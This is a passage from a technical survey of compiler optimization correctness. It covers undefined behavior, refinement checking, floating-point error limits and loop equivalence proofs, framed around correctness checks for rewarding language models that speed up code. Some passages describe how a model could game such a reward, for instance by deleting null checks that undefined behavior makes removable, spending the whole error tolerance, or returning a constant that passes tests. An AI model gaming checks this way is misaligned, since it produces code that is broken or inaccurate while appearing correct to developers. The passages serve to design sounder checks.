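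The direct fix is to check the pointer before using it. Kernel developers also used the option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` to make GCC keep such checks everywhere. *[patch 01/24] Add -fno-delete-null-pointer-checks to gcc CFLAGS*, posted by Kroah-Hartman (2009), describes the same mistake in a wireless driver, where GCC had also removed the check.

### An endless loop in a SPEC benchmark

GCC 4.8, released in 2013, used undefined behavior to work out how many times a loop could run. This broke 464.h264ref, a video-compression program in the SPEC CPU 2006 benchmark suite. The following loop adds up the absolute values of the 16 elements of an array d, numbered 0 to 15:

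```
for (dd = d[k=0]; k < 16; dd = d[++k])
    satd += (dd < 0 ? -dd : dd);
```

After handling the last element, the loop increases k to 16 and reads d[16], which doesn't exist, before testing whether to stop. The program never uses that value, so the mistake had been harmless. But because reading d[16] is undefined behavior, GCC inferred that k never reaches 16. It therefore treated the condition k < 16 as always true, and the compiled loop never ended.

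In a GCC bug report, a user insisted that the loop was valid C. A GCC developer replied that it was not, and that once a program enters the loop, "anything can happen". The user accepted that the code was invalid, but argued that the compiler should warn about such code or leave it unoptimized. SPEC declined to supply corrected source, so GCC's developers added an option to turn the analysis off.

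GCC's release notes warned that programs such as 464.h264ref and 416.gamess might no longer work. *[PATCH] Update changes.html about -Wno-aggressive-loop-optimizations* (Jelinek, 2013) proposed adding that GCC would warn about undefined behavior in some loops with a known number of iterations instead of exploiting it. A programmer who signs as PMM (2013) wrote on a Linaro mailing list that a late patch had kept the released version from breaking the benchmark.

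The analysis also affected the database PostgreSQL. Lane's *Disable -faggressive-loop-optimizations in gcc 4.8+ for pre-9.2* turned the analysis off for older versions because GCC could wrongly treat some variable-length arrays as fixed-length.

### STACK's search for unstable code

*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) measured how common such code is. The paper calls code unstable if a compiler may change it under the rules of C, but not under a stricter dialect in which overflow wraps around and a null pointer is address zero. Its tool, STACK, uses a solver to try to simplify each piece of a program twice, first with no assumption about undefined behavior and then assuming that none occurs. If only the second attempt succeeds, STACK reports the code as unstable.

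They also gave six typical safety checks to 12 compilers:

| Check | What it should catch | Compilers that deleted it |
|---|---|---|
| `p + 100 < p` | a pointer that wraps around | 6 |
| `!p`, after using p | a null pointer | 4 |
| `x + 100 < x` | signed overflow | 8 |
| `x + 100 < 0`, with x positive | signed overflow | 3 |
| `!(1 << x)` | a shift by too many places | 1 |
| `abs(x) < 0` | the lowest integer, which has no positive counterpart | 4 |

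Every compiler tested deleted at least one check. A 2001 version of GCC deleted one, and the 2013 version deleted five. Some compilers deleted checks even at their lowest optimization level, so lowering the level does not reliably prevent the problem.

STACK found unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 C and C++ packages in the Debian Linux distribution, or about 40%. Some of this code consisted of redundant checks that a compiler can safely remove. But developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs that STACK had found in widely used software, including 32 in the Linux kernel. All 11 of its reports for the Kerberos login system identified real bugs, and only four of its 68 reports for PostgreSQL concerned harmless redundant code.

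One of the PostgreSQL bugs was triggered by dividing the lowest 64-bit integer, -2^63, by -1. The result should be 2^63, which is one too large to represent. PostgreSQL's developers had tried this division in 2006 and concluded that it was fine, but they had probably used a 32-bit machine, where a library routine returned -2^63. On 64-bit x86 processors, the division instruction stops the program instead, so a single query could crash the database server. PostgreSQL checked for overflow only after the division.

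The developers then wrote a new check that negated the number and compared its sign before and after. Negating -2^63 also overflows, so this check relied on undefined behavior for the one input it was meant to catch. None of the 12 compilers deleted the check, but a later compiler version could.

Automatic test generation can miss these problems too. Wang and colleagues give the example of KLEE, which generates tests by analyzing the paths through a program. KLEE treats signed overflow as wrapping, so the check `x + 100 < x` works in KLEE even though GCC deletes it.

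### Refinement as a formal rule

All of these deletions are correct under the rule that compilers use for refinement. Let f(x) be the set of results that the original may give on input x, and let g(x) be the set of results that the rewrite may give. The rewrite refines the original if

g(x) ⊆ f(x) for every input x.

For most inputs, f(x) contains a single result, and the rewrite has to match it. If the original has undefined behavior on x, f(x) contains every possible result, so the rewrite may do anything.

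The original TUN driver code already has undefined behavior when tun is null, so a version without the check is a valid refinement, and a sound refinement checker would approve it. A speed reward that relied on such a checker could reward a language model for finding undefined behavior in the original and deleting the code meant to handle it. Developers can avoid this by defining the original's behavior with stricter rules, like those of Wang and colleagues' dialect. Reading address zero then has a defined result, so deleting the check changes what the program does, and the checker rejects the rewrite.

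### Undef and poison

LLVM's IR also needs milder forms of undefined behavior. Suppose a loop computes a + b on every iteration, and the compiler moves the addition before the loop so that it runs only once. If the loop runs zero times, the original program never adds the numbers, but the optimized one does. If overflow immediately made the whole program undefined, the optimization could introduce undefined behavior that the original did not have.

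LLVM gives an overflowing sum a value called poison. Poison spreads through most calculations that use it, but does no harm if the program never uses the result. The behavior becomes fully undefined only if the poison reaches an operation with an outside effect. LLVM reserves immediate undefined behavior for operations that can stop the processor, such as dividing by zero.

A weaker value, undef, stands for an unknown number, such as the contents of uninitialized memory. If an overflowing sum were undef, a compiler could not justify replacing a + b > a with b > 0. Suppose a is the largest 32-bit integer and b is 1. The original comparison would be false whatever value the sum took, because no 32-bit integer is greater than the largest one, but the rewrite returns true. With poison, the comparison is itself poison, so the rewrite may return anything.

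### Checking LLVM with Alive and Alive2

Such rules are easy to get wrong, so researchers built tools to check LLVM's optimizations against them. Alive, which was also used to cross-check Souper, verifies general rules for replacing one piece of code with another. Its successor, Alive2, checks the optimizations that LLVM performs while compiling a program, so it can catch mistakes in the compiler's code as well as in the rules that code implements.

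Undef values make checking refinement harder than comparing two outputs. If the original code contains them, a counterexample is valid only if no choice of those values could have made the original produce the rewrite's result.

Popescu and Lopes used an extended version of Alive2 to look for undefined behavior that their own study had missed. The tool also exposed two bugs in LLVM. In one, the optimization that combines loop iterations produced code that wrote to addresses that did not meet the original program's alignment requirements. In the other, Clang gave some type information in C++ programs the wrong size.

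Alive2 analyzes one function at a time, so it misses errors in optimizations that span several functions. It also checks loops only up to a limited number of iterations, and it can run out of time on large functions.

### What Souper brought to light

Sasnauskas and colleagues found that several SPEC benchmarks misbehaved after Souper optimized them, unless the researchers stopped Souper from exploiting undefined behavior. When they used Souper to optimize LLVM itself, some of LLVM's tests gave wrong answers even with that precaution, and they suspected that LLVM was using uninitialized memory. They compared Souper to a hostile version of STACK that breaks programs instead of warning about them.

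Some of the errors came from LLVM's optimizer. A faulty optimization can introduce undefined behavior into a correct program, but if no later stage of the compiler exploits it, the compiled program still works and passes its tests. LLVM had several long-standing bugs of this kind, and Souper's stronger search exploited the undefined behavior they introduced. The team could reduce the problem by turning off three of LLVM's optimization passes or by making Souper's rules stricter.

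As language models improve, a correctness check for a speed reward could fail in the same way. A loophole that earlier models never used may become a common way to earn the reward, so good results with a weaker model are limited evidence that the check is safe for a stronger one.

### How much speed it buys

Compiler developers have long defended these optimizations by saying they make programs faster. In *Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C*, Lopes argued that the gains were not negligible and cited a loop that became 39% faster. Such gains can come when a loop uses a 32-bit counter to index an array on a 64-bit processor. If the compiler can assume the counter won't overflow, it can store the counter as a 64-bit number and avoid converting it on every pass. Lopes suggested measuring the effect of each kind of undefined behavior separately, which Popescu and Lopes later did.

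They identified 18 ways in which LLVM exploits undefined behavior and used a compiler option to disable each one, writing 12 of the options themselves. They then compiled 24 programs totaling 7.3 million lines of code and ran 129 performance tests on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. To limit noise, they ran each program on a single core, turned off features that vary the processor's speed, and ignored differences of less than 2%.

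They concluded that the overall gains were minimal. Disabling all 18 at once had the largest effect, and ARM programs were more sensitive than Intel or AMD ones. But with link-time optimization, which lets the compiler analyze a whole program, the ARM programs became faster on average when LLVM stopped exploiting undefined behavior.

Popescu and Lopes traced the causes of 12 notable changes, including these:

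| Program | What LLVM could no longer assume | Change in speed | Can the compiler recover the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| simdjson | C++ objects start at suitably aligned addresses | -13% | yes, with link-time optimization |
| espeak | pointers into different objects never overlap | -4.2% | yes, with moderate changes to LLVM |
| simdjson | conditions that the programmer promised are true | -4% | no |
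| sqlite | data in memory has its usual alignment | -3% | no |
| jpegxl | divisions never fail | +7% | (no loss) |

The gain in jpegxl came from the position of a busy loop rather than from division. The added checks happened to move the loop to an address where the processor could decode it faster.

A large gain in one loop can have little effect on the whole program. If a loop takes 5% of a program's running time and becomes 1.4 times as fast, the total falls by only 1.4%, which is within the range the study ignored. Other programs may benefit more. Popescu and Lopes cite studies of scientific computing that put the possible gain from perfect information of this kind at up to 20%.

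The study also left some undefined behavior in place, such as reading outside an array, because defining it would slow programs considerably. For the kinds it covered, the results suggest that a speed reward could use stricter rules with little loss of real speed.

### Warnings, options and changes to the language

Compiler developers also argue that the programs are at fault because they break the rules of the language. Wang and colleagues point out that a compiler can't easily distinguish a useful deduction from a harmful one. The inference that removed the TUN check also removes null checks that really are unnecessary.

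Critics reply that almost nobody can follow the rules. Regehr, in *It's Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior*, guesses that basically all large programs execute undefined behavior, including GCC and LLVM. PMM complained of "adversarial optimisation", in which a program that works today silently breaks when compiled with the next version of GCC. Wang and colleagues took a middle position and proposed that compilers warn programmers when undefined behavior leads the compiler to delete code.

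Programmers can turn off some of the assumptions with compiler options such as `-fwrapv`, which makes signed overflow wrap around. But Popescu and Lopes caution that a program with undefined behavior can remain unpredictable even with such options.

Sanitizers add checks to a program to report undefined behavior when it happens. According to Sasnauskas and colleagues, LLVM's sanitizer can detect every kind of undefined behavior that Souper exploits. Most sanitizers make programs too slow for everyday use, and they only find errors that the chosen inputs trigger. The slowdown need not affect a speed reward, because developers can run the correctness tests with a sanitizer and time a separate copy of the program without one.

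The language can also change. Popescu and Lopes list proposals to make certain infinite loops well defined in C++ and to set local variables to zero automatically. Reported slowdowns from zeroing local variables range from 4% for the Linux kernel to 13% for a benchmark suite. Their own compiler option slows programs less. It substitutes zero only where LLVM's optimizer would otherwise have replaced an uninitialized read with undef.

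## Floating-point code: trading accuracy for speed within a bound

The checks described so far accept a rewrite only if it gives exactly the results the original allows. This suits integers but is too strict for floating-point numbers, which computers use for most fractions and most very large or very small values. A double-precision number, or double, has 64 bits and holds about 16 decimal digits. The processor rounds any result that needs more.

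Because of rounding, the order of floating-point operations can change the result. Just above 10^16, a double can hold only even numbers, so 10^16 + 1 rounds back to 10^16, and (10^16 + 1) - 10^16 gives 0. The reordered version, (10^16 - 10^16) + 1, gives the correct answer, 1. A checker that required identical results would reject the reordered version, even though it is more accurate. Developers of floating-point optimizers therefore usually allow results to differ within some limit.

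### Counting in units in the last place

Rounding error is the difference between a computed result and the exact one. Programmers often measure it in units in the last place (ULPs). One ULP is the gap between neighboring floating-point numbers near a given value. For doubles between 1 and 2, a ULP is 2^-52, or about 2.2 × 10^-16, and just above 10^16 it is 2. The IEEE 754 standard requires addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to return the nearest representable number, so each is off by at most half a ULP.

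These errors add up over several operations. Lee, Sharma and Aiken (2018) point out that computing x^4 as x × x × x × x is off by more than one ULP for some inputs.

Measuring error in ULPs works for both large and small numbers, but it can mislead near zero, where floating-point numbers are very close together. A program that returns 10^-16 instead of 0 is off by more than 4 × 10^18 ULPs, a difference that would matter to few users.

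### STOKE with an error allowance

*Stochastic Optimization of Floating-Point Programs with Tunable Precision* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2014) adapts STOKE's random search to floating-point code. Counting wrong bits no longer makes sense, because 1 and the next double below it differ in 53 bits. The user instead chooses a limit η, and the error of a rewrite R of the original T on a test t becomes

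max(0, ULP(R(t), T(t)) - η),

where ULP(a, b) is the distance between a and b in ULPs. With η = 100, a rewrite that is 40 ULPs off has no error, and one that is 130 ULPs off has an error of 30. Within the limit, only speed affects the cost.

With this change, STOKE produced less precise versions of functions from Intel's handwritten numeric library, and these ran up to six times as fast as the originals. It also sped up a ray tracer, a program that renders images by following rays of light, by about 30%.

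The most closely studied rewrite comes from S3D, a simulation of burning fuel that spends much of its time computing e^x. S3D's developers wrote this function in assembly, and *Verifying Bit-Manipulations of Floating-Point* (Lee, Sharma and Aiken, 2016) describes how it works. The code first splits x into N × log 2 + d, where N is an integer and d is small, so that e^x = 2^N × e^d. It then approximates e^d by summing the series 1 + d + d^2/2 + d^3/6 and so on, up to the d^12 term.

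With a limit of 10 million ULPs, STOKE found a version that stops at d^8 and stores log 2 less precisely. It has 28 lines instead of 38 and runs 1.6 times as fast, which sped up S3D's diffusion task by 27%. The new version's results are still correct to about nine digits, which is enough because S3D loses precision elsewhere.

STOKE dropped as many terms as the limit allowed. The approximation is worst when d is about -0.35. Stopping at d^8 gives an error of about 1.7 million ULPs there, but stopping at d^7 would give about 45 million, well over the limit. A language model rewarded for speed within a numerical tolerance has the same incentive, since accuracy beyond the tolerance earns no reward and usually makes the code slower.

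### Looking for the worst input

The solvers of the time could not verify most of these rewrites, so Schkufza and colleagues replaced the proof with a second random search. This search keeps the rewrite fixed and moves from one input to a nearby one, mostly toward larger errors but sometimes toward smaller ones, and records the largest error it finds. If that error is over the limit, the input that produced it is a counterexample and the rewrite fails.

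Even if the search finds no error over the limit, the rewrite may still exceed it on some input. The search's guarantee is asymptotic, so it is certain to reach the worst input only if it runs forever. STOKE stops the search when a statistical test indicates that it has converged, so the largest error found is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

For S3D's function, the largest error the search found was 1,730,391 ULPs. Two years later, Lee and colleagues proved that the error never exceeds 1.9 million ULPs for x between -4 and 4, so the search's result was within about 10% of the true maximum.

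Their proof had to handle code that mixes floating-point and bit operations. The code computes 2^N by adding 1,023 to N and shifting the result left by 52 places, which produces the bits that represent 2^N as a double. Lee and colleagues split the input range into 13 intervals on which N stays constant, so that 2^N is a known number and only ordinary arithmetic remains. They then bounded the error on each interval. Because of rounding, 36 inputs near the boundaries did not clearly belong to any interval, so the researchers ran the program on each one. The proof relies on Mathematica, which doesn't produce a certificate that another program could check.

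The search probably did well here because the error changes smoothly with x, so errors at nearby inputs guide it toward the input with the largest error. It would have no such guidance toward an error that occurs only at a single isolated input.

People who test mathematical libraries face the same limits. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) compared 13 libraries in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*. In single precision, which uses 32 bits, they could try every input of a one-argument function, so the errors they report are true maximums. For e^x, the maximum error ranges from 0.500 ULP in LLVM's library to 1.94 ULP in NVIDIA's. In double precision, they had to search for large errors by repeatedly splitting the range and sampling the most promising parts, so they report only the largest known errors.

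### The sign of zero at Delft

Schaap (2022), another student at TU Delft, tested the floating-point version of STOKE in *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*. Schaap wrote three small programs and checked STOKE's rewrites only with randomly generated tests.

The first program was signum for doubles. STOKE produced a rewrite in each of five runs, and all five were wrong for zero, with one returning -1 and the others 1. Random tests almost never include zero, which Massalin had added by hand for the integer version. The smallest positive double correctly gives 1, so nearby values wouldn't guide even a search over inputs to the error. The rewrites weren't measurably faster than GCC's code either.

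The second program adds up evenly spaced numbers in a loop. STOKE usually found no improvement, but once it returned a program that could run forever. Schaap attributes this to rounding, since adding a small number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged. A simpler fault in the printed code is that it leaves the loop only if the number of steps is exactly one, so it never finishes for two or more.

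The tests may have missed this because STOKE, when generating them, discards any input that makes the original program loop for too long. A random positive 32-bit step count is typically around a billion, so STOKE would discard nearly all such inputs. Most of the remaining tests would have a negative step count, for which both versions return 0 without entering the loop.

The third program searches for a zero of a cubic polynomial. With no error allowed, STOKE's version was 1.07% faster than the code from GCC 12.1. With 30 ULPs allowed, it was slower than the code from GCC 4.9, the older compiler whose code STOKE starts from. A larger allowance can't make the best possible program slower, because every program that meets the strict limit also meets the loose one, so either the search did worse or the measurement was inaccurate. Schaap suspects the measurement, because the experiments ran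 over two days and small differences in a machine's setup can change running times by more than 1%.

Two of the three programs have loops, whereas the 2014 experiments mostly used code without them, so the Delft results are weak evidence against the published speedups. They are stronger evidence that random tests can miss errors larger than 30 ULPs.

### Deriving a bound

Some tools prove a bound on rounding error that holds for every input in a given range. *Rigorous Estimation of Floating-Point Round-Off Errors with Symbolic Taylor Expansions* (Solovyev, Baranowski and colleagues, 2018) describes one such tool, FPTaylor. The paper's introductory example is the expression t / (t + 1) in single precision, for t between 0 and 999.

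Each operation returns the exact result times 1 + e, where e is at most ε = 2^-24 in size. The computed sum is therefore (t + 1)(1 + e1), and the final result is

t / (t + 1) × (1 + e2) / (1 + e1).

Subtracting the exact value t / (t + 1) gives the error:

t / (t + 1) × |e2 - e1| / (1 + e1) ≤ t / (t + 1) × 2ε / (1 - ε).

Since t is at most 999, t / (t + 1) is at most 0.999. That is small enough to cancel the effect of dividing by 1 - ε, so the error is always less than 2ε = 2^-23, or about 1.2 × 10^-7. (The rule for e can fail for results extremely close to zero. Here that isn't a problem, because for such a small t the sum rounds to 1 and the division is exact.)

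A cruder method bounds each step separately. The sum can be off by up to 512ε, and the division multiplies that error by t / (t + 1)^2. If the tool treats the two t's as independent, it may use t = 999 in the numerator and t = 0 in the denominator. The bound is then about 0.03, some 256,000 times larger. A programmer who needed an error below 0.001 might switch to double precision unnecessarily.

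FPTaylor avoids this by keeping the error as a formula in t and finding the formula's maximum over the whole range. Solovyev and colleagues found that its bounds were at most 1.9 times the largest errors that a search could find. FPTaylor can also write out a proof for a separate program to check, and this checking exposed a bug in an early version of FPTaylor. The tool handles only code without loops or branches.

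Daisy, which Darulova and colleagues presented in 2018, proves similar bounds and uses them for optimization. It can reorder a formula or store some variables in lower precision, then check that the proved error is still within the user's limit.

### Sampling, and flags with no limit

Precimonious, a tool that Rubio-González and colleagues presented in 2013, also lowers the precision of variables to save time. But it checks accuracy by running the program on inputs that the user supplies, so the error may exceed the limit on other inputs.

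Herbie, which Panchekha and colleagues introduced in 2015, rewrites formulas to make them more accurate, and newer versions also optimize for speed. It estimates the error by comparing the formula's results with a high-precision calculation on sampled inputs. For example, log((1 + x) / (1 - x)) gives 0 for x = 10^-17 instead of about 2 × 10^-17, because both 1 + x and 1 - x round to 1. Herbie rewrites this as log1p(x) - log1p(-x), where log1p is a library function that computes log(1 + x) accurately for small x.

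STOKE would reject this improvement under almost any error limit, because it measures error against the original program's output, and 0 and 2 × 10^-17 are more than 4 × 10^18 ULPs apart. Developers who reward a model for faster numerical code can avoid rejecting such improvements by comparing the code's results with a high-precision calculation instead.

GCC's `-ffast-math` flag also trades accuracy for speed, but it sets no limit on the error. It lets the compiler treat floating-point numbers more like real numbers, for example by reordering sums, and assume that special values such as infinity never occur. Intel's sine function corrects for rounding error with terms of the form (a - (a + b)) + b. With a = 10^16 and b = 1, a + b rounds to 10^16, and the term equals the 1 that was lost. In exact arithmetic these terms would be zero, so a compiler that follows the rules of real arithmetic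 can delete them.

The flag does make some programs faster. In Schaap's polynomial test, GCC with `-ffast-math` clearly beat STOKE at every allowance. But a rewrite that is no less accurate than fast-math code has no stated accuracy at all, so "as good as the compiler's fast-math output" is a poor standard for a reward. (GPU kernels raise a related problem, because they often add numbers in a different order from the original.)

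### Proofs and primitives since 2025

Compilers could eventually replace such flags with proved limits. As a first step, *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (2025) applies Vellvm, a formal model of LLVM's IR, to fused multiply-add. This instruction computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. The compiler may use it if the results with and without it differ by no more than a derived rounding error. The work covers only this transformation because Vellvm can't yet track errors through a whole program.

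Proved limits on rounding error can be too cautious to be useful, since they have to cover large errors that almost never happen. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026) starts from FPTaylor's formulas and derives limits that the error exceeds only with a small, stated probability. These probabilistic limits are riskier in a speed reward than in ordinary analysis, because an optimizer may favor programs whose errors fall in the rare cases the limits don't cover.

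*Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Jonas Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) uses Herbie to find which new library functions would help a program most. Its tool, GrowLibm, looks for formulas that recur during Herbie's search and estimates how much a fast, accurate version of each would improve the code. With expert-written versions of the suggested functions, parts of three scientific programs ran up to 2.2 times as fast at the same accuracy. One part of the map-projection library PROJ rose from 56.0% to 93.5% on Herbie's accuracy scale.

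One of the suggestions was log((1 + x) / (1 - x)), which appears in eight places in PROJ. The expert version is a short polynomial, accurate only for x between about -0.17 and 0.17. At x = 0.5, it would be off by about 3.6 billion ULPs. In the team's example map projection, x can't exceed 0.082, because it depends on how much the Earth's shape differs from a perfect sphere.

### Choosing the limit

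An optimizer tends to use all the error it is allowed, so the limit must be an error the user would accept on every input the program may receive. The limit must also specify the range of inputs, as the PROJ polynomial shows.

The choice of error measure matters as much as the size of the limit. If a reward accepts any answer within 0.001 of the right one, and a function's values are all smaller than that, a program that always returns 0 passes every test, and no program is faster. A relative limit rules this out, but near zero it can reject harmless differences, as can a limit in ULPs. Developers can use a relative limit for most values and an absolute one close to zero, provided the absolute limit is well below any value that matters.

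An error limit also applies to only one piece of code at a time. If a model rewrites twenty functions in a simulation and introduces the maximum allowed error in each, the errors can add up or grow in later steps, so the final output needs its own limit.

For standard functions such as logarithms, developers may no longer need an error allowance. A correctly rounded function always returns the floating-point number nearest to the exact answer, so there is only one right result and a test can require it bit for bit. Gladman and colleagues write that correct rounding now takes very little extra computation in single precision and for most double-precision functions, with reference versions that are faster than current libraries. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* that by February 2026 at least one library had a correctly rounded double-precision version of every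 one-argument function in the C99 standard except four. In an update that August, Zimmermann reported that Intel's library lets programmers choose between its usual logarithm, `log`, and a correctly rounded one, `cr_log`.

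## Code with loops and memory

Most of the proofs described so far cover short pieces of code without loops. But programs spend most of their running time in loops, which usually read and write memory. Loops and memory access both make equivalence much harder to prove.

No checker can decide equivalence for all programs. Given any program P, let g(x) run P for x steps, then return 1 if P has finished and 0 if it has not. P never finishes if and only if g is equivalent to a function that always returns 0. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore tell whether any program ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

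The argument works only if x is unlimited. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state, but even a small memory has too many states for this to be practical. Practical checkers therefore sometimes have to return "unknown".

### Summing the numbers from 1 to n

Suppose the original adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and all variables are unsigned 32-bit integers:

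```
unsigned s = 0;
for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
    s += i + 1;
return s;
```

The rewrite returns n * (n + 1) / 2, which needs no loop and takes a few cycles for any n.

The simplest way to check it is bounded unrolling. The checker replaces the loop with k copies of its body, each preceded by the loop's exit test, and considers only inputs for which the loop ends within k iterations. The result has no loop, so an SMT solver can compare it with the formula. With k = 3, the solver proves that the two agree for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. According to the University of Washington course notes, this proves nothing about runs that need more iterations.

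Here the proof would succeed for every k up to 65,535. At n = 65,536, the product n * (n + 1) is 4,295,032,832, which overflows 32 bits and wraps around to 65,536. The formula then returns 32,768 instead of 2,147,516,416. It loses the top bit of the answer, so it is wrong on exactly half of all 32-bit inputs.

An obvious fix, halving whichever of n and n + 1 is even before multiplying, works for every input except the largest, where n + 1 wraps around to zero and the rewrite returns 0 instead of 2,147,483,648. Unrolling the loop far enough to reach that input would take more than four billion copies of its body. Tests would probably miss the error too, because the original runs for more than four billion iterations on that input, and STOKE's test generator discards inputs that take so long.

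Computing the product in 64 bits, halving it and keeping the lower 32 bits is correct for every n. To prove this, the checker needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every iteration. In this case it is s = i(i + 1)/2, with the right side computed in the same way as the rewrite. The proof has three parts:

1. At the start, i and s are both 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If it holds for some i, the next iteration adds i + 1 to s. This gives i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so the invariant holds for i + 1.
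3. The loop ends when i = n, so s equals the rewrite's result.

None of the three parts contains a loop, but together they cover every n. With the original faulty formula, the second part fails at the step from 65,535 to 65,536.

The difficulty is finding the invariant. *Quokka* (2025), which describes a system that uses language models to propose invariants, notes that correct ones are easy to find, because any condition that is always true qualifies. But the invariant must also be strong enough to prove the result. For example, s ≥ 0 holds for every unsigned number and proves nothing here. A failed proof may therefore mean only that the invariant was too weak.

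### Matching two loops

If the rewrite also has a loop, the checker can compare the two loops directly. This is easier than working out what each one computes, because the checker only has to show that their states correspond as they run.

Compiler researchers developed this idea for translation validation, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed in 1998. Proving that a compiler is correct for every program is very hard, so a translation validator checks each translation separately. In 2000, Necula applied the approach to an optimizing compiler. A typical validator works in three steps:

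1. It matches points in the two programs, such as the starts of corresponding loops.
2. For each pair of points, it finds a relation between the two programs' variables and memory.
3. It proves that running both programs from one pair of points to the next preserves the relation, and that the final relation implies equal results.

*Counterexample-Guided Correlation Algorithm for Translation Validation* (Gupta, Rose and Bansal, 2020) describes matching the original loop with the new one as a difficult subproblem. Necula's method matched each iteration of the original loop with one iteration of the new loop, which fails if the new loop handles several elements at a time.

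If a transformation is known in advance, a developer doesn't have to repeat the proof for every program. The University of Washington notes describe PEC, a tool that proves that a general rule, such as one for unrolling or merging loops, is correct for every program the rule applies to.

### When two pointers refer to the same place

Memory complicates the relation between the two programs because different pointers can refer to the same location, which programmers call aliasing. Suppose a loop adds the elements of an array a to a total in memory:

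```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    *total += a[i];
```

A faster version keeps the sum in a register and writes it to memory once at the end. This is usually correct, but suppose `a` contains 1 and 2, and `total` points to the second element. The original first changes that element from 2 to 3, then adds it to itself and gets 6. The faster version has the 3 only in the register, so it adds the old value, 2, from memory and gets 5.

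With two pointers, a checker has to consider only whether they are equal, apart from partial overlaps. But ten addresses can coincide in 115,975 different ways. Checkers often simplify the problem by assuming that certain pointers never alias, and the proof is then valid only where that is true. (Code that runs in several threads at once can also have races between them.)

*Conditionally Correct Superoptimization* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2015) makes such assumptions explicit. It extends superoptimization to rewrites that are equivalent to the original only when their inputs meet certain conditions. In the example above, the condition could be that `total` does not point into `a`. The superoptimizer has to find useful conditions and prove that the two versions are equivalent whenever those conditions hold, even if the code has loops. The resulting x86 code often ran several times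 as fast as the output of production compilers.

If a rewrite is proved correct only under some condition, that condition has to hold when the program runs. If the callers don't guarantee it, the program can test the condition first and run the original code when the test fails. The test takes time, so a speed reward should be based on the rewrite's running time with the test included.

### Learning the relation from test runs

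STOKE's developers extended their work to loops in several projects, including the conditional superoptimizer. In *Data-Driven Equivalence Checking* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2013), they used test runs to find the relation between two loops. Suppose one loop counts i = 0, 1, 2 while the other moves a pointer through addresses 1000, 1004 and 1008. Linear algebra finds the equation that fits all the recorded values, pointer = 1000 + 4i, and a solver then tries to prove every iteration preserves it. The method assumed both loops run the same number of times.

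Churchill, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client*, built a superoptimizer that used bounded verification to guide its search and a fully sound check to decide which rewrites to accept. Native Client was a system in the Chrome browser for running untrusted machine code safely. The superoptimizer optimized 13 string functions from the C library, with a median and average speedup of 25%.

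Churchill, Padon and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking*, removed the restriction to equal numbers of iterations. In their main example, a simple loop flips all the bits of an array's 32-bit elements one element at a time. The fast version flips two elements at once, after handling the first element separately if the length is odd. For five elements, the two versions match at these points:

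| Elements flipped | Counter i in the simple loop | Elements left in the fast version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

The checker finds and uses these matches as follows:

1. It runs both functions on test inputs and records their states.
2. It guesses a simple relation that identifies matching states. In this example, both functions are about to process the same address.
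3. It collects the paths that the two functions take between matches. Here, two iterations of the simple loop go with one of the fast loop. It then checks these pairs of paths on held-out tests.
4. It learns further relations from the recorded values, such as length - i = elements left.
5. An SMT solver tries to prove that every pair of paths preserves the relations. The checker drops any relation that fails and repeats the proofs until all the rest succeed.
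6. The solver also has to show that no other pair of paths is possible, and that the functions end with the same results and memory.

If this fails for every guess in step 2, the checker returns "unknown". Unlike a test filter, it uses tests only to make guesses, which the solver must then prove. Poor tests can therefore make the checker miss a correct rewrite, but they can't make it accept a wrong one.

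Churchill and colleagues compared lightly optimized code for 28 functions with the heavily optimized versions from two compilers. They proved 55 of the 56 pairs equivalent, and the attempt on the remaining pair timed out. The median proof took 45 CPU-hours and cost about $0.45 on rented machines. The longest took 1,166 CPU-hours but finished in 4.6 hours because many machines ran in parallel.

The high success rate applies to a selected set of functions. The team left out 26 functions that had calls, two-dimensional arrays, indirect memory access or loops whose order the compiler could swap. They also replaced floating-point numbers with integers and assumed that different arrays don't overlap.

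The checker took only 3.3 minutes on one core to verify the GNU C library's handwritten strlen, which finds the length of a string. This strlen reads eight characters at a time and can read past the end of the string. That is safe because x86-64 processors control access to memory in much larger blocks, usually 4 KB. But the checker doesn't model illegal reads, so it could approve a rewrite that crashes by reading from a forbidden block.

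The method can't verify rewrites that change the order of an unlimited number of memory writes, which rules out several common optimizations for array code. It also requires every repeated step to advance both programs, so it can't prove that the summing loop equals a formula with no loop.

### Language models as proof writers

Researchers now use language models to supply the missing invariants. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool Trivet, which, unlike the 2019 method, can handle a loop replaced by code without one. Trivet writes the outline of a proof in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and GPT-5.5 fills in the gaps. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, then checks the finished proof.

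In one example, the original divides n by a to get x, then counts how many times it can subtract b from x. The rewrite divides n by a × b directly. The model has to find an invariant that connects them, such as

q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋,

where q is the number of subtractions so far and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, x starts at 33, and the left side is 0 + 8. After one subtraction, x is 29 and the left side is 1 + 7. At the end, x is 1 and q is 8, the right answer.

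Trivet verified all 14 correct loop rewrites in the test set and refuted 13 of the 14 wrong ones. Typical proofs took 25 to 30 minutes. The tool can't yet handle memory or floating-point numbers, and the original code can contain only one simple loop.

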